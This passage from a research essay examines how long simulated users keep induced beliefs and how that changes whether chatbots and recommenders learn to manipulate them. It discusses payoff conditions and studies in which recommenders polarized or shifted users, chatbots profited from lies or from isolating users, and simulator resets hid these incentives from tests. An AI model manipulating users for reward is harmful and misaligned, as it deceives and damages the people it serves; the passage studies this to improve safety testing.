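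The models may also find different arguments convincing than people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. They paired each of 3,016 marked replies with an unmarked reply to the same post. Eight models played the author of the post and judged each reply separately.

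The models agreed with the real authors only slightly more often than chance. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) to 0.178 (GPT-5.5). All of them were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, but in different directions. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors were accepting replies that had not convinced the author, while most of GLM-4.7's were rejecting replies that had.

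People were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in material the post had not mentioned, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to the writer's credibility. Every model became harder to persuade when the researchers asked it to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the author.

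The Reddit marks are an imperfect record of persuasion. A poster may have been partly convinced by a reply without marking it, or may never have read it, so some of the models' apparent mistakes could be correct predictions. Single replies also differ from conversations in which the persuader can answer objections. But if the models' predictions about which arguments work differ this often from people's responses, the models will probably give the wrong persuaders high scores, even if the average shift is right.

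### The argument for calibration

Calibration depends on four assumptions. The first is that people lose induced belief shifts regularly enough for a curve to describe the loss. The second is that follow-up surveys measure that curve well enough to set the simulator's parameters. The third is that the simulated user reacts to messages enough like a person for the fading shift to be realistic. The fourth is that this remains true when an AI system has learned through training to persuade the simulated user. If all four hold, a developer can run a month of simulated sessions to estimate what would have happened to people.

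The assumption of regular loss is doubtful for beliefs in general, because changes in moral judgements and the effects of campaign advertising persisted so differently over two weeks. Calibration could allow f and τ to differ between kinds of belief, but each pair of values needs its own follow-ups, and most kinds of belief have been measured at most once after the conversation. A designer testing a chatbot on a new subject would also have to guess which kind of belief it involves.

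Follow-up surveys measure group averages, and even a whole curve of averages does not determine what happens to individuals. Suppose each person's belief fades as a simple exponential, at a rate λ that differs between people according to a gamma distribution, a common formula for quantities that are usually small but occasionally large. The group average is then exactly

(1 + t/c)^(−k)

where k and c describe how the rates are spread. A population in which some people forget within days and others hardly forget for years can therefore produce the power law above, although no single person follows it.

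A developer who only needs the average opinion after a month can ignore this. To find out whether a chatbot permanently persuades a small group of people, she has to measure the same individuals enough times to separate real change from noise in their answers.

The findings of Pohl, Chen and their colleagues count against the assumption that simulated users react realistically. A designer can correct some of the errors. She can take starting beliefs from a survey instead of letting the model invent them, and if simulated users move twice as far as people on average, she can halve every shift. But halving doesn't change which arguments persuade simulated users most, so those who are moved by the wrong messages will still be moved by them, though less.

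Training an AI system against the simulator makes this worse, because training reinforces whatever the simulated user responds to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that if simulated customers don't resist sales pressure, training will reward pressure tactics that real customers ignore or punish. The human data behind a fitted curve come from persuaders who had never trained against the simulator, so a good fit to those data doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for a system that has.

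One possible defence is to test the trained system on simulated users that run on a different model. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), trained with rewards based on a simulated user's inner beliefs, also worked on models not used in its training, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one model. This is weaker evidence about how it would work on people, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with humans. A tactic that exploits a weakness common to language models would pass this test.

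A fitted curve has another limitation that better human averages would not remove. If f and τ are the same for every conversation, then

D(t) = R(t) × D(0)

and whichever tactic produces the largest shift today also produces the largest shift next month. An AI system rewarded for the user's belief a month later would learn the same behaviour as one rewarded immediately. With people, some tactics may well last longer than others. Participants who had written their own explanation for a false belief held on to it more firmly after a debriefing, for example. To represent this, f would have to depend on what happened in the conversation, and fitting that relationship would require follow-ups on people who had experienced different tactics.

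Calibration is therefore most defensible when the simulator is used to estimate the average retention of one kind of belief, after conversations like those in the human study, with a persuader that has not trained against the simulator. Each use beyond these conditions needs separate evidence.

### Testing a fitted simulator

As the two curves show, a simulator's good fit to the data used to set its parameters proves little. Proper validation has to compare the simulator with people in situations the designer did not use for fitting.

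The human side of such a study would cover varied topics, such as a new policy, a familiar myth and a moral judgement. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to a persuasive conversation or an unrelated control conversation, and to a follow-up after a week, a month, three months or ten months. Most participants would answer only one follow-up, so that remembering an earlier answer couldn't affect their result. A smaller group could answer all four, to show how individuals differ.

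Each participant would have a simulated counterpart that starts from that participant's first rating. The counterpart would have the persuasive conversation and the control conversation in separate runs.

Researchers could start with existing data for the control group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used an American panel that answered up to 16 surveys between April 2020 and January 2021. For each survey, the simulated respondents received the real person's latest answers to other questions, so they never had to maintain an opinion from one survey to the next on their own. Researchers could instead give them only the answers from the first survey and ask them to answer the last. This would show whether simulated opinions change by a realistic amount when nobody has tried to persuade the respondents, though it couldn't measure an induced shift.

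The designer would then set f and τ from the follow-ups after a week and a month, and write down the simulator's predictions for three and ten months before looking at the later human results. This test on a held-out horizon can expose a wrong curve only if the survey is precise enough. With the precision of the British study, any retention between about 0.03 and 0.26 would count as a match at ten months, so a simulator could pass with nearly twice the true value or a quarter of it.

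To test held-out topics, she would fit the parameters on some topics and predict retention on others. This test matters more for practical use, because developers will want to test chatbots on topics for which nobody has follow-up data. She should choose topics on which the conversation has a large immediate effect, because a given error at follow-up then causes a smaller error in retention. An error of 0.74 points at follow-up would be an error of 0.06 in retention if the immediate shift were 12.9 points, but 0.15 if it were 5.

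In both tests, the simulator's predictions should be compared with simpler ones, such as assigning every subject the average retention of the subjects used for fitting. When code applies the decay, the language model contributes nothing to the curve itself, so if the simulator predicts no better than this average, there is no evidence that it can predict which beliefs last.

The study would also need a persuader that had trained against the simulator. Researchers could train it on a harmless subject, such as how to decide drawn football matches, and then have both the original and the trained version talk to people and to simulated users. Suppose training increases the belief change remaining after a month by 10 points in simulated users but by only 2 points in people. The simulator would then have overstated the effect of training by a factor of five, even if its decay parameters were exactly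 right for ordinary conversations.

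## How the assumed lifetime changes the result of a manipulation test

A manipulation test checks whether an AI system learns to change its users because changed users give it more reward. Some changes increase the reward only if they last into a later session. In these cases, whether the system learns to manipulate a simulated user can depend on how long she keeps a new belief.

### When shifting a user pays

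The argument for expecting such manipulation assumes that a developer rewards a chatbot for its results over many sessions with the same user, that a user whose beliefs have shifted gives more reward in later sessions than she otherwise would, and that the shift lasts long enough for the chatbot to collect that reward. If all three assumptions hold, the chatbot gets more reward overall by shifting the user's beliefs, as long as it doesn't lose too much reward at the start by doing so.

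The developer determines whether the first premise holds by choosing how to count reward. Whether the second holds depends on the belief. Persuading a user to support a policy probably won't make her give higher ratings for help with her tax return, but getting her to trust the chatbot more than she trusts her friends might. The simulator's memory determines whether the third premise holds.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the cost as an opportunity cost, the reward a system gives up while it is busy influencing someone. Influence is worthwhile only if the later gain is larger. With retention R(t) included, the condition for n later sessions is

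c < g × S, where S = γR(t₁) + γ²R(t₂) + … + γⁿR(tₙ)

Here c is the reward given up in the persuasive session, g is the extra reward per session from a user who has kept the whole shift, and t₁ to tₙ are the times from the persuasion to each later session. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that reward gets in training if it arrives one session later. The condition assumes that a user who has kept half of the shift gives half of the extra reward.

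S measures how many sessions' worth of the full gain the chatbot collects. If γ is 0, later sessions don't count in training, so S is 0 however well the user remembers. A reset also makes S 0, because it sets every R to 0.

### Twelve monthly sessions

Suppose the user returns once a month for a year after the persuasion, and the developer does not discount later reward (γ = 1). Then S is 0 if the simulator resets between visits, and 12 if it carries the full history and the user never forgets.

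For people, S comes from the two curves fitted to the British follow-ups. The anchor curve gives about 2.1, with 12 × 0.14 = 1.68 from its permanent part and 0.37 from its temporary part. The power law gives about 2.4.

The table shows the chatbot's net gain if a fully shifted user adds one point of reward per session and the persuasion subtracts either one point or three.

| Assumed lifetime of the shift | S | Net gain if c = 1 | Net gain if c = 3 |
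|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Running summary, 97% kept per rewriting | 9.9 | +8.9 | +6.9 |
| Full history, no forgetting | 12 | +11 | +9 |
| Human anchor curve | 2.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Human power law | 2.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |

If persuading the user lowers the chatbot's reward by one point, manipulation would bring a net gain with people, but a simulator with resets gives the chatbot no reason to learn it. If persuasion lowers the reward by three points, manipulation would not bring a net gain with people, but it brings a large one in a simulator without forgetting. The choice of design can therefore reverse the result in either direction. The choice between the two human curves matters only if the penalty for persuasion is between 2.1 and 2.4 times the gain per session.

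S depends more on how much people retain in the long run than on the shape of the curve. If true retention at ten months is at the low end of its confidence interval, S is 1.0 with an anchor and 1.2 with a power law. At the high end, S is 3.3 with an anchor and 3.5 with a power law. A developer can still use the condition if her estimate of the cost is well outside the range from 1.0 to 3.5.

An average curve can still be misleading if the extra reward depends on a threshold. Suppose users give extra reward only while they keep at least half of the shift. If every user keeps 40% of it after a month and less after that, the chatbot gets no extra reward in any monthly session. If 40% of users keep all of it after a month and the rest lose it completely, the average is the same, but the chatbot gets extra reward from the users who kept it.

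Over a longer period, persuasion may increase total reward even if it greatly reduces reward at first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and can never return to the original one after a change. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change, a system that maximizes reward over a long enough horizon will always cause it, however much reward it loses at first.

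The theorem depends on the change being irreversible. If the user never forgets, S grows by 1 every session, and a chatbot makes up a five-point loss by the sixth monthly session. It needs 34 sessions (nearly three years) on the anchor curve and 41 on the power law. If the user lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, S would never exceed 0.67 and the chatbot would never make up the loss. Whether any of the shift is permanent therefore matters over long horizons, but the human follow-ups are too imprecise to determine this.

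### Daily sessions and repeated persuasion

If the user returns every day, the chatbot can make much of its gain before she forgets. The table gives S without discounting, assuming a 32-session window and a 360-day year.

| Assumed lifetime of the shift | 12 monthly sessions | 30 daily sessions | 360 daily sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full history, no forgetting | 12 | 30 | 360 |
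| Sliding window | 12 | 30 | 31 |
| Running summary, 97% kept per rewriting | 9.9 | 19.4 | 32.3 |
| Human anchor curve | 2.1 | 18.9 | 71.5 |
| Human power law | 2.4 | 16.8 | 80.5 |

A simulator without forgetting gives less than twice the human value of S over a month of daily sessions, but five or six times the human value over a year of monthly sessions. A sliding-window simulator overestimates S over the year of monthly sessions, but gives less than half the human value over a year of daily sessions. A developer who checked the sliding-window simulator against human behaviour at one frequency of use could therefore get the wrong answer at another.

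The chatbot can also renew a belief change that is fading. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give an example in which a recommender can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first showing, which earns a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing earns +100. Bob would return to his old views as soon as the showings stopped, but continuing them earns more reward because he now enjoys the content that keeps him persuaded. The total reward is positive from the third showing onward. If a simulator reset Bob after every showing, each one would earn −100.

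Adding human forgetting to the example can change the result, depending on how often sessions occur. Suppose Bob stands for many users who either keep their new views until the next session or lose them completely, and the system keeps showing conspiracy theories only to those who have kept them. With monthly sessions, 40% of users still hold the new views after one month, 16% after two, and so on. The later gains never add up to more than 67 points per user, less than the 100 lost at the start. With daily sessions, 92% to 97% of those who hold the new views keep them from one session to the next, and the system is ahead by the third showing, as in the original example.

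Forgetting also affects which transcripts an experimenter needs to read. If simulated users never forget, a chatbot may learn to persuade them once and then behave well in every later session. If they forget like people, the chatbot would have to keep persuading them, and the experimenter could catch it in any session.

### Experiments with users who change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this incentive on simulated users whose preferences carried over from one recommendation to the next. The users were simulated with equations rather than language models. Each user's preference and each item were directions on a circle, and engagement was higher when the two directions were closer. After seeing a set of items, the user chose one and then adjusted her preference, balancing what she liked now against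 what she expected to see in future.

Most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, especially those near 270, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. With random recommendations, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximize long-term engagement (γ = 0.99) and a short-sighted one to maximize only the next response (γ = 0). The long-term recommender drove users far from their starting preferences and concentrated them in one region, on the opposite side from where they would have drifted naturally. The short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but much less strongly.

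They then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained versions of the recommenders with a penalty for unwanted shifts. The reward for these versions combined all three scores with equal weight, so it was lower when users liked the items only because their preferences had changed.

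| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users with their original preferences would have found its items worthless. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement somewhat.

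For these results, the researchers used the true equations behind the users' preferences, which nobody has for real people. They therefore also trained a model to infer preferences from 7,500 records, each covering ten rounds of what a user had seen and chosen. They used this model to predict how users would change with a new recommender. A long-term recommender trained on the learned model still scored much better by users' initial preferences with the penalty (5.61) than without it (−1.24).

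But the learned model made manipulation look less harmful than it was. It gave the unpenalized long-term recommender from the table a combined score of 8.91, while the true equations gave 6.33. It still ranked that recommender below the penalized one, which is enough to choose between them. But the inflated score could mislead a developer who wanted to know whether a recommender was acceptable at all.

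Carroll, Dragan and colleagues doubt that the results would carry over directly to real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world and probably change in more complicated ways. Learning these changes might take far more data, and the method needs a reasonably accurate model of how preferences lead to choices. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so it can't be used to estimate how often manipulation is rewarded in practice. In the simulation, preferences change only when the user receives recommendations, so a month without any would have no effect.

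*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) makes the trade-off between loss and gain easier to see. Its recommender chose 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

With left-wing users, the recommender first showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's views. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks, and spent the second half on left-wing posts, which now got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked because it could not shift them. The same pattern appeared with several kinds of left- and right-wing users not used in training.

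A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, and neither chance could rise above 75%. Showing her a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lost 0.3 expected clicks, and each later left-wing post could gain at most 0.35. Seven right-wing posts would lose 2.1 clicks and fifteen left-wing posts could gain up to 5.25, so the strategy could increase total clicks only if she kept, on average, more than 40% of the largest possible shift. That is plausible if she saw all the posts in one evening. If she saw one a month and forgot as quickly as the British participants, she would keep less than 20% on average.

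The manipulation also added little reward. A simple rule that recommended sources at random for the first third and then kept recommending the most-clicked one earned a similar amount, yet the trained recommender adopted the polarizing strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A system can therefore learn to manipulate users even when a harmless strategy earns about as much.

### Scoring by the user's original preferences

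A developer could try to remove the incentive by scoring every session according to what the user wanted at the start. Any new views the chatbot gives the user then can't directly raise its reward. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if a user is already a conspiracy theorist when scoring begins, the chatbot's best strategy is to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his preferences and leaving him unhappy.

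"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which of a user's preferences should count, such as her current, final or initial ones. It finds that each either permits some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. One of the cautious options allows only behaviour that the user would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences she could come to have. A developer running a manipulation test therefore needs to report which version of the user scored the result, as well as how long her beliefs lasted.

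### When training hides the incentive

Even if manipulation would increase a system's reward, the system may not learn to manipulate. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, however long it trains. The paper shows that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

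One of the researchers' tests is a repeated game in which cooperating lowers an agent's score by half a point in the current round (c = 0.5) and raises it by one point in the next round only (g = 1). They trained agents with a discount factor of γ = 0, so the later benefit should not have influenced them, and ordinary training almost never led them to cooperate.

They then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that had been cooperating often did well because of their own earlier choices, so selection copied them and cooperation spread. Another learning method, Q-learning, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs even without selection.

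To hide the incentive again, the researchers rotated the agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. Cooperation then fell to nearly its original level in most cases. Rotation works somewhat like an episode reset, since an agent gains nothing from improving a situation it is about to leave. But it did not work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendation, where selection between recommenders led to faster and larger changes in users' interests.

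A chatbot developer could reveal a hidden incentive in the same way. Suppose she trains ten versions on simulated users who reset after every conversation, then releases the one that real users return to most often over three months. None of the versions could have learned in the simulator to change users for a reward in a later conversation. But if one happens to make people more dependent on it, she is more likely to release that version, and a test on the same simulator would not detect the effect.

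### Manipulation that pays within one conversation

One might object that none of this matters much, because Williams and colleagues found that chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users in conversations of only one or two exchanges. The payoff condition can include such cases with one more term:

c < g₀ + g × S

where g₀ is the extra reward from manipulation within the same conversation. If g₀ is larger than c, manipulation pays even when S is 0. For flattery that earns a high rating immediately, the objection is right, and a simulator with resets is enough to find the problem.

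The objection fails when g₀ is smaller than c. A chatbot that discourages a user from seeing her friends may get a poor rating that day and benefit only if she relies on it more in later months. With resets, training teaches the chatbot to avoid discouraging her. A developer who sees this good behaviour can't tell whether the chatbot would also behave well with users who remember.

Lasting effects can also make manipulation less rewarding for the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system with a longer horizon would therefore not always choose clickbait, as a short-sighted one would.

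Suppose a lie earns a chatbot three extra points today but loses it one point in each later session while the user fully distrusts it. Over twelve later monthly sessions, the chatbot ends up three points ahead if the simulated user is reset between sessions, and nine points behind if the user never forgets. If distrust faded like the British participants' opinions, the chatbot would still end up 0.6 to 0.9 points ahead. But the British studies measured opinions about policies, and distrust after a discovered lie may last much longer. A simulator that gives both the same lifetime could therefore reward a chatbot for lies that would lose it the trust of real users.
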